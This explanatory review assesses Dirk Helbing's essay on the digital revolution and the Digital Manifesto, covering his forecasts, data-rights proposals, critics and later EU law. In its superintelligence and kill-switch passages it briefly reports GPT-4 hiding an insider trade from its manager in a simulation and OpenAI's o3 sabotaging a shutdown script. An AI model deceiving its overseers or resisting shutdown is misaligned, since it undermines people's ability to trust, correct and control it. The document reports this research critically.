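In *Machine Intelligence*, a later article, Helbing himself says that a centralised experiment in Chile worked surprisingly well for its time. In the early 1970s, factories reported their production to a control centre, which sent back instructions for adjusting it. He says the system also helped the government through a general strike. The military coup of 1973 ended the experiment, so it is unknown how the system would have performed over decades.

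### The forecast about China

In a footnote, Helbing expects China to undergo "a major transformation towards a more democratic state in the coming years", and this prediction is the clearest test of his political theory. He relies partly on a statistical analysis by the physicist Jürgen Mimkes, who argues that countries move from autocracy to democracy once income per head passes a certain level. He also reads the Chinese government's growing efforts to control information as a sign of instability.

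The forecast was wrong, since China abolished the two-term limit for its president in 2018 and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023. The essay's 2019 reprint left the prediction unchanged. Helbing went wrong partly by reading tighter censorship as a sign of a nervous government, when it can also be a sign of a strong one. Singapore is also hard to explain with the income theory, because it is far richer than most democracies. Helbing replies in *Machine Intelligence* that Singapore has been a tax haven and imports much of its innovation from freer countries.

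Surveillance also does not always hold back innovation. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that repression and innovation reinforced each other in China's facial-recognition industry. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and these purchases reduced later protests. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software, including products for ordinary commercial customers.

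Helbing's argument has better support on economic growth. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues estimated in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming democratic raises a country's income per head by about 20% after 25 years. This supports his view that autocracy harms the economy, but an autocracy can survive for a long time despite that harm. His main historical example is capitalism's defeat of centralised communism, and the Soviet Union lasted almost seventy years. His phrase "not for long" is very difficult to refute because he gives no date.

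### Big data against explanatory models

Helbing also denies that a ruler would need so much data. He thinks a model that explains how something works often does better with a little of the right data than a program that searches for patterns in everything. He notes that the particle physics laboratory CERN immediately deletes 99.9% of its measurements and keeps what it needs to answer a particular question.

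His favourite failure is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from people's searches. According to Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), it was predicting more than twice the official American share of doctor visits for flu-like illness in early 2013. Google had kept changing its search engine, which changed what people searched for. Helbing prefers a model he published with Dirk Brockmann in 2013. It replaces the distance between two places on a map with an "effective distance",

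$$d=1-\log P,$$

where $P$ is the share of travellers leaving the first place who go to the second. Busy air routes make distant cities close. Measured this way, an epidemic spreads outwards at a fairly steady speed, so that its arrival times become much easier to predict.

The comparison is a little unfair, since Google was estimating how many people were ill that week, while Brockmann and Helbing were trying to predict where a new disease would arrive next. Their model also requires a great deal of flight data, but it doesn't require a file on every passenger, and that matters more for Helbing's case against surveillance.

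Weather forecasting has since become a strong counterexample to his general claim. Programs that learn from past weather now often beat physical models. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and that season Google DeepMind's model was among the most accurate at predicting where Atlantic storms would go. The atmosphere is a standard example of an unstable system, so instability does not rule out useful forecasts.

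Societies are probably harder to predict than the weather. Storms follow the same physical laws as they did forty years ago, but a recession today involves different banks, technologies and laws from one in the 1980s. Forecasting a bank's collapse can also cause it, whereas forecasting a hurricane doesn't change its path. Weather forecasting also owes a lot of its success to theory. Many of the weather programs learned from historical records that meteorologists had reconstructed by combining measurements with a physical model, and nobody has a comparable reconstruction of society.

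### One superintelligence or many?

Helbing bases his view of superintelligence on his view of kings. He argues that even a very intelligent machine would make mistakes, which could be disastrous if it governed a whole society. His worry that it might lie was reasonable. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn reported that GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, used an illegal tip and then hid this from its manager.

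Helbing was more hopeful about thinking machines in a 2015 answer published by Edge, a website where scientists discuss an annual question. He expected such machines to learn that cooperation and diversity are valuable, and suggested that it might be better to let them develop their own ethics. This seems at odds with the essay, in which he fears machines that escape human control. In both texts, though, he wants a network of many intelligences, including human ones, instead of a few extremely powerful machines.

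As of late 2026, the most capable AI models come from a handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because few others can afford the computing power to train them. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese and some months behind. This is much closer to the concentration Helbing warned about than to the decentralized network he favored, although control is still divided among rival companies in two countries.

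Helbing recognises in *Machine Intelligence* that spreading the technology is also dangerous. He complains that criminals and terrorists can get free machine-learning software too, and adds that whoever has the most powerful AI might be able to control all the others. If so, many weaker systems would offer little protection against a much stronger one.

A group of machines can also fail without a stronger rival. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues tested groups of five AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Each group shared a resource, such as the fish in a lake, that recovered each month if the agents left enough of it. With most of the language models tested, the agents used the resource up, and even the best model preserved it in only about half of the runs, though newer models may do better. Helbing hopes that personal digital assistants will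 coordinate a diverse society, but they could fail in the same way if each served only its own user.

Helbing's case for many intelligences is strongest when a single machine in charge has the wrong goal or a malicious owner, because it then matters a great deal whether anyone else can object. The other intelligences would also have to be different from that machine. Copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistake, much like people who have all read the same feed.

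## What did the essay recommend, and what came of it?

In the third part of *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, Helbing makes more than thirty recommendations, most of them only a sentence or two long. Those on data start from informational self-determination, which he wants people to exercise through personal data stores. A footnote cites openPDS, a prototype from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that stores the data from a person's phone. To use the data, an app must send the store a question, and the store computes the answer and returns only that. For example, a music app could find out that its user is out running without getting a record of where.

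Helbing also wants people to be able to correct wrong data, challenge the results of an analysis and receive compensation when misuse of data unfairly disadvantages them. When American Express cut his credit limit, Kevin Johnson needed the right to challenge such a result.

Helbing recommends that big data analyses meet the same level of statistical significance as trials of new medicines, but this recommendation is weaker than it looks. That level usually means that chance alone would produce such a strong result less than 5% of the time. A drug trial tests one main hypothesis, but a program that searches for patterns may test 10,000, and about 500 of them would pass by chance even if none were real. Helbing also asks analysts to treat each pattern as a hypothesis and test it again by a different method, which is a much better safeguard.

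Helbing admits that his rules might raise costs and slightly reduce efficiency, but he expects them to cost less than the damage they prevent. He puts the annual loss from cybercrime at $3 trillion. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, had estimated a little over $400 billion in 2014. The rules may still be cheaper than the damage, but he doesn't estimate what they would cost.

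Helbing wants companies to be responsible for building AI systems that people can control, and users to be responsible for controlling them properly. Insurance or a public scheme would compensate anyone harmed. Services should have a backup plan that keeps them running at a minimum level when an automated system fails. Independent experts would check the important conclusions of a superintelligence, and both the government and opposition parties would have access to the machine, because people will disagree about its goal function. Giving opposition parties access is one of the essay's best proposals, since it leaves the choice of goal to politics.

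Helbing also wants superintelligent machines to contain a mechanism that destroys them if they get out of control. A capable machine might interfere with this mechanism, so it needs to be somewhere the machine can't reach. In 2025, Palisade Research tested whether OpenAI's model o3 would let a script shut it down. The model sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been told to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, it did so in 79 of 100.

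Helbing proposes to counter manipulation with labels that distinguish advertisements, opinions and facts, and with a free way to opt out. He also wants to limit the effect that an attempt at manipulation may have. This limit would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to measure the effect by running or ordering the kind of experiment on users that Helbing objects to.

His most original proposal in this area is that users should choose their own information filters. They could switch between filters for what is most popular, most controversial or trendy among friends, or ask for a surprise. They could also write, change and share filters, so that better ones would spread. Since 2023, the social network Bluesky has offered something very similar by letting people build feeds that others can subscribe to.

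### The Digital Manifesto

Many of these proposals reappeared in the Digital Manifesto. The German text came out in 2015, and *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* printed it in its January 2016 issue. *Scientific American* published the English version by Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017) on 25 February 2017.

Helbing's eight co-authors came from different fields. Bruno Frey is an economist, Gerd Gigerenzer a psychologist who studies how people deal with risk, Ernst Hafen a biologist and former president of ETH Zurich, and Michael Hagner a historian of science. Yvonne Hofstetter, a lawyer, ran an artificial intelligence company. Jeroen van den Hoven works on the ethics of technology, Roberto Zicari on databases, and Andrej Zwitter on international relations and ethics.

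Hafen and Hofstetter differ on how much data people should share. In his signed contribution to the Scientific American version, Hafen proposes that people pool copies of their health data in cooperatives that they own, because medical research would benefit. He helped to found such a cooperative, MIDATA, in Switzerland in 2015. Hofstetter advises people to share as little data as they can.

Together they asked for ten things:

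1. more decentralised information systems
2. support for informational self-determination and participation
3. more transparency, to increase trust
4. less distorted and polluted information
5. information filters that users control
6. social and economic diversity
7. systems that work together more easily
8. digital assistants and tools for coordination
9. support for collective intelligence
10. digital literacy, so that citizens act responsibly online

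The German companion text by Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *Eine Strategie für das digitale Zeitalter*, is more specific. It calls for a law under which companies would automatically send people a copy of their data, in a standard format, to a personal data mailbox. There, people would decide who could use which data, for what purpose and for how long, and unauthorised use would be punishable. The nine also want leading scientific institutions to act as trustees for data and algorithms that are now outside democratic control. This is in tension with their first principle, since a few institutions would hold a great deal of power.

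The essay and the manifesto both say that the automation of society is next and that society stands at a crossroads, and both reject the "wise king". In a footnote to the essay, Helbing compares manipulative technologies to a magic wand, which becomes the king's main instrument in the manifesto. Both make nearly the same case for distributed control and user-controlled filters, and both follow their proposals with the question "What are we waiting for?"

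Even so, the source list in the German version by Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur*, and the reading list in the English version both name Helbing's book *The Automation of Society Is Next* but not the essay. The essay's role as groundwork is therefore inferred from the shared content. The essay refers to draft chapters of a book on the digital society, so Helbing may have used the same drafts for both texts.

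### Big nudging and elections

In the essay, Helbing had called the extreme case of what worried him "Big Manipulator". The manifesto's nine authors gave this worry a catchier name, "big nudging". The German version says big nudging aims at the *Gleichschaltung* of many people's actions, using the word for the Nazis' forced alignment of German institutions. The English version refers more mildly to bringing actions into line.

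In a signed box, Helbing argues that nudging hasn't worked, because global warming, terrorism and cybercrime have got worse even though 90 countries use it. This is a poor argument, since nudges such as canteen layouts and tax reminders were never expected to stop terrorism. He is more convincing when he compares a nudge to a medicine. Whoever uses a nudge should have good evidence that it works and tell people about the side effects, and the person being nudged should make the final decision. He also praises Richard Thaler's favourite example, satellite navigation, where the driver sets the destination and can ignore the advice. Helbing therefore doesn't object to digital guidance as long as the user chooses the goal.

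The manifesto also makes a much bolder political claim than the essay does, that whoever controls this technology can win elections. Gigerenzer supports this with an experiment from the 2014 Indian election, in which manipulated search results led undecided voters to favour a candidate. He puts the candidate's gain at an estimated 20 percentage points.

Epstein and Robertson published the experiment in 2015, along with four other experiments, as *The search engine manipulation effect*. Their headline figure of 20% or more is a relative increase. If a third of undecided voters favoured a candidate beforehand, a 20% increase would raise that share by about seven points, to 40%. The participants also used a mock search engine in a single session, without the rival messages that voters encounter during a real campaign. Biased search results could decide a close election, but this falls far short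 of the power to win elections at will.

### The Citizen Score and the vaccine

China's Citizen Score is the manifesto's most memorable example. Helbing and colleagues describe a points account for every Chinese citizen that would depend on their clicks, political conduct and friends' behaviour. The score would determine loan terms and access to certain jobs and travel visas. The English reading list includes a news report about an American Civil Liberties Union warning, but no Chinese document.

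China has not introduced a national score of this kind. The account appears to mix a government plan with a commercial product. In 2014, the government published a plan for a "social credit system" covering companies, officials and citizens. In January 2015, Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched Sesame Credit, a voluntary service that gave its users a score between 350 and 950. The company based the score on five factors, including personal connections, and a high score could make it easier to get a visa for Singapore.

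The government's own system consists mainly of records and blacklists, many of them about companies, as Vincent Brussee explained in 2022 in *China's social credit score – untangling myth from reality*. But some cities experimented with scores. Rongcheng, for example, gave each adult 1,000 points, then added points for good conduct and deducted them for bad conduct. In December 2020, the central government told local authorities that penalties needed a legal basis.

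People blacklisted for disobeying a court order to pay a debt may be unable to buy a plane ticket, and by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17.5 million such purchases. The manifesto was wrong about the single score but right that the state would use records of people's conduct to restrict their travel. It probably also overestimated how unpopular this would be. When Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users for a 2019 paper, 80% approved of social credit systems.

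The vaccine example is more misleading. The nine use it to illustrate the side effects of steering a whole population. They recall that in 2009 the authorities wanted everybody to get vaccinated against swine flu, and that "a certain percentage" of those vaccinated then developed narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden attacks of sleep. They call it fortunate that no more people got vaccinated.

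The vaccine Pandemrix carried a real but small risk of narcolepsy for young people. Nohynek and colleagues reported in 2012 that Finns aged 4 to 19 who had received it developed narcolepsy at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, compared with 0.7 among the unvaccinated. This came to about one extra case for every 16,000 young people vaccinated. In England, Miller and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the vaccine caused one extra case for every 52,000 to 57,500 doses given to children and teenagers.

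The manifesto leaves out how much illness the vaccine prevented, which also affects whether low uptake was fortunate. Dawood and colleagues estimated in 2012 that swine flu had killed about 284,000 people worldwide in its first year. The vaccination campaign also wasn't an example of big nudging, because it didn't tailor its message to personal profiles. The Finnish researchers measured the side effect by linking vaccination records to hospital records, which is a good argument for the careful use of health data that Hafen recommends.

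### What the critics said

The German computer scientists who replied to the manifesto disagreed mostly with its tone. Besold (2017), in *Wider Vernunft und besseres Wissen?*, called it alarmist where it should have been alarming, and thought this harmed its cause. Much in the text supports him. For example, the nine predict that in about ten years the world's data will double every twelve hours. At that rate, data would grow by a factor of $2^{60}$, or about a billion billion, in a month. No storage industry could keep up for long, and the forecast had not come true by 2026. The English version repeats the forecast, along with the vaccine example.

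Dietrich Meyer-Ebrecht, on the other hand, thought the manifesto wasn't biting enough. In FIfF-Kommunikation (2015), the journal of an association of German computer professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility, he called it valuable and important, but too heterogeneous and loosely argued to reach readers who weren't already worried. He also asked why his own association had been so quiet on the subject. His criticism is compatible with Besold's, since a text can exaggerate and still lack focus. A shorter manifesto with one well-checked example would have satisfied both of them better.

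In *Propheten einer digitalen Apokalypse?*, Broy (2017) compared digitalisation to the arrival of the car a century ago and considered scaremongering out of place. But the comparison also supports the case for regulation, since cars became acceptable partly because governments introduced driving licences, speed limits and compulsory insurance. Helbing's essay cites safety rules for cars as a model for regulating data.

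In *Eine Ethik für Nerds*, Weikum (2017) emphasised the opportunities of machine learning and suggested considering a public-service internet, similar to public broadcasting. Some media scholars have since taken up this idea, arguing that a public broadcaster with a channel on YouTube only strengthens YouTube. Unlike user-controlled filters alone, a public-service internet would give people an alternative to the big platforms, but it would need protection from the government that finances it.

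By September 2024, the Scopus database had recorded 106 citations of the 2019 reprint of the manifesto's Scientific American version. In April 2026, Neuberger, Bimmer and colleagues, in *Mensch und Gesellschaft in der digitalen Transformation*, listed "Helbing et al. 2016", apparently the manifesto, among appeals that merely demand stronger digital rights. They want the debate to move on to how such demands can be put into practice. This criticism is a little unfair to the proposal for a data mailbox, which is quite concrete, but the nine didn't work out who would run the mailboxes or pay for them.

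### What became law

European law now covers many of the same subjects, but not because of the essay. The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012, more than three years before the essay, and Helbing cites a newspaper article on the draft in a footnote.

Since May 2018, the GDPR has given people the right to get a copy of their personal data, have errors corrected and be compensated for damage. Companies risk fines of up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. People can also receive data in a machine-readable format, but this right is narrower than the manifesto's data mailbox because they have to ask, and it covers only data they have provided, not a company's conclusions about them.

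Court cases have shown how the rights to compensation and challenge work in practice. The Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to guess which political parties people might favour, and a man who felt insulted by its guess about him demanded 1,000 euros. In his case, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR entitles people to compensation only if it caused damage, although even minor damage can count. Later that year, the court decided that a credit agency's score is an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. This gives borrowers roughly the right Helbing wanted them to have, to challenge their scores. In November 2025, the Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data, which would weaken the right to a copy of one's data.

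The Digital Services Act comes closest to Helbing's proposal on filters. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union must offer at least one version of their recommendations that is not based on profiling. They must also label ads, and may not use profiling to target ads at minors. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep their choice of feed, because the apps had been switching users back to the profiled feed.

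But the law only lets users switch filtering off, while Helbing wanted a market of filters. Switching it off may also achieve less than he hoped. In a 2023 study, Guess and colleagues gave thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change.

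A separate regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It requires labels on political advertisements, and advertisers may use personal data to target them online only if people have explicitly agreed. This addresses part of the concern about elections raised in the manifesto, but it doesn't cover a search engine that quietly reorders its ordinary results.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned two practices that resemble the manifesto's main targets. The first is AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, leading them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made and that is likely to cause significant harm. Big nudging could escape this ban, because it may change each person's behaviour only slightly. The second is social scoring, by companies or governments, when the score leads to bad treatment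 in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. A bank may still judge applicants by their finances.

The Act also requires that people oversee "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, and be able to stop them. The systems must be robust enough to cope with faults, and the Act suggests backup plans for this. These requirements resemble Helbing's plan B. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest. It did not propose postponing the bans on manipulation and social scoring.

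Liability law has changed more slowly. The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. A revised directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. People will be able to claim compensation from a manufacturer for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they will normally have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm.
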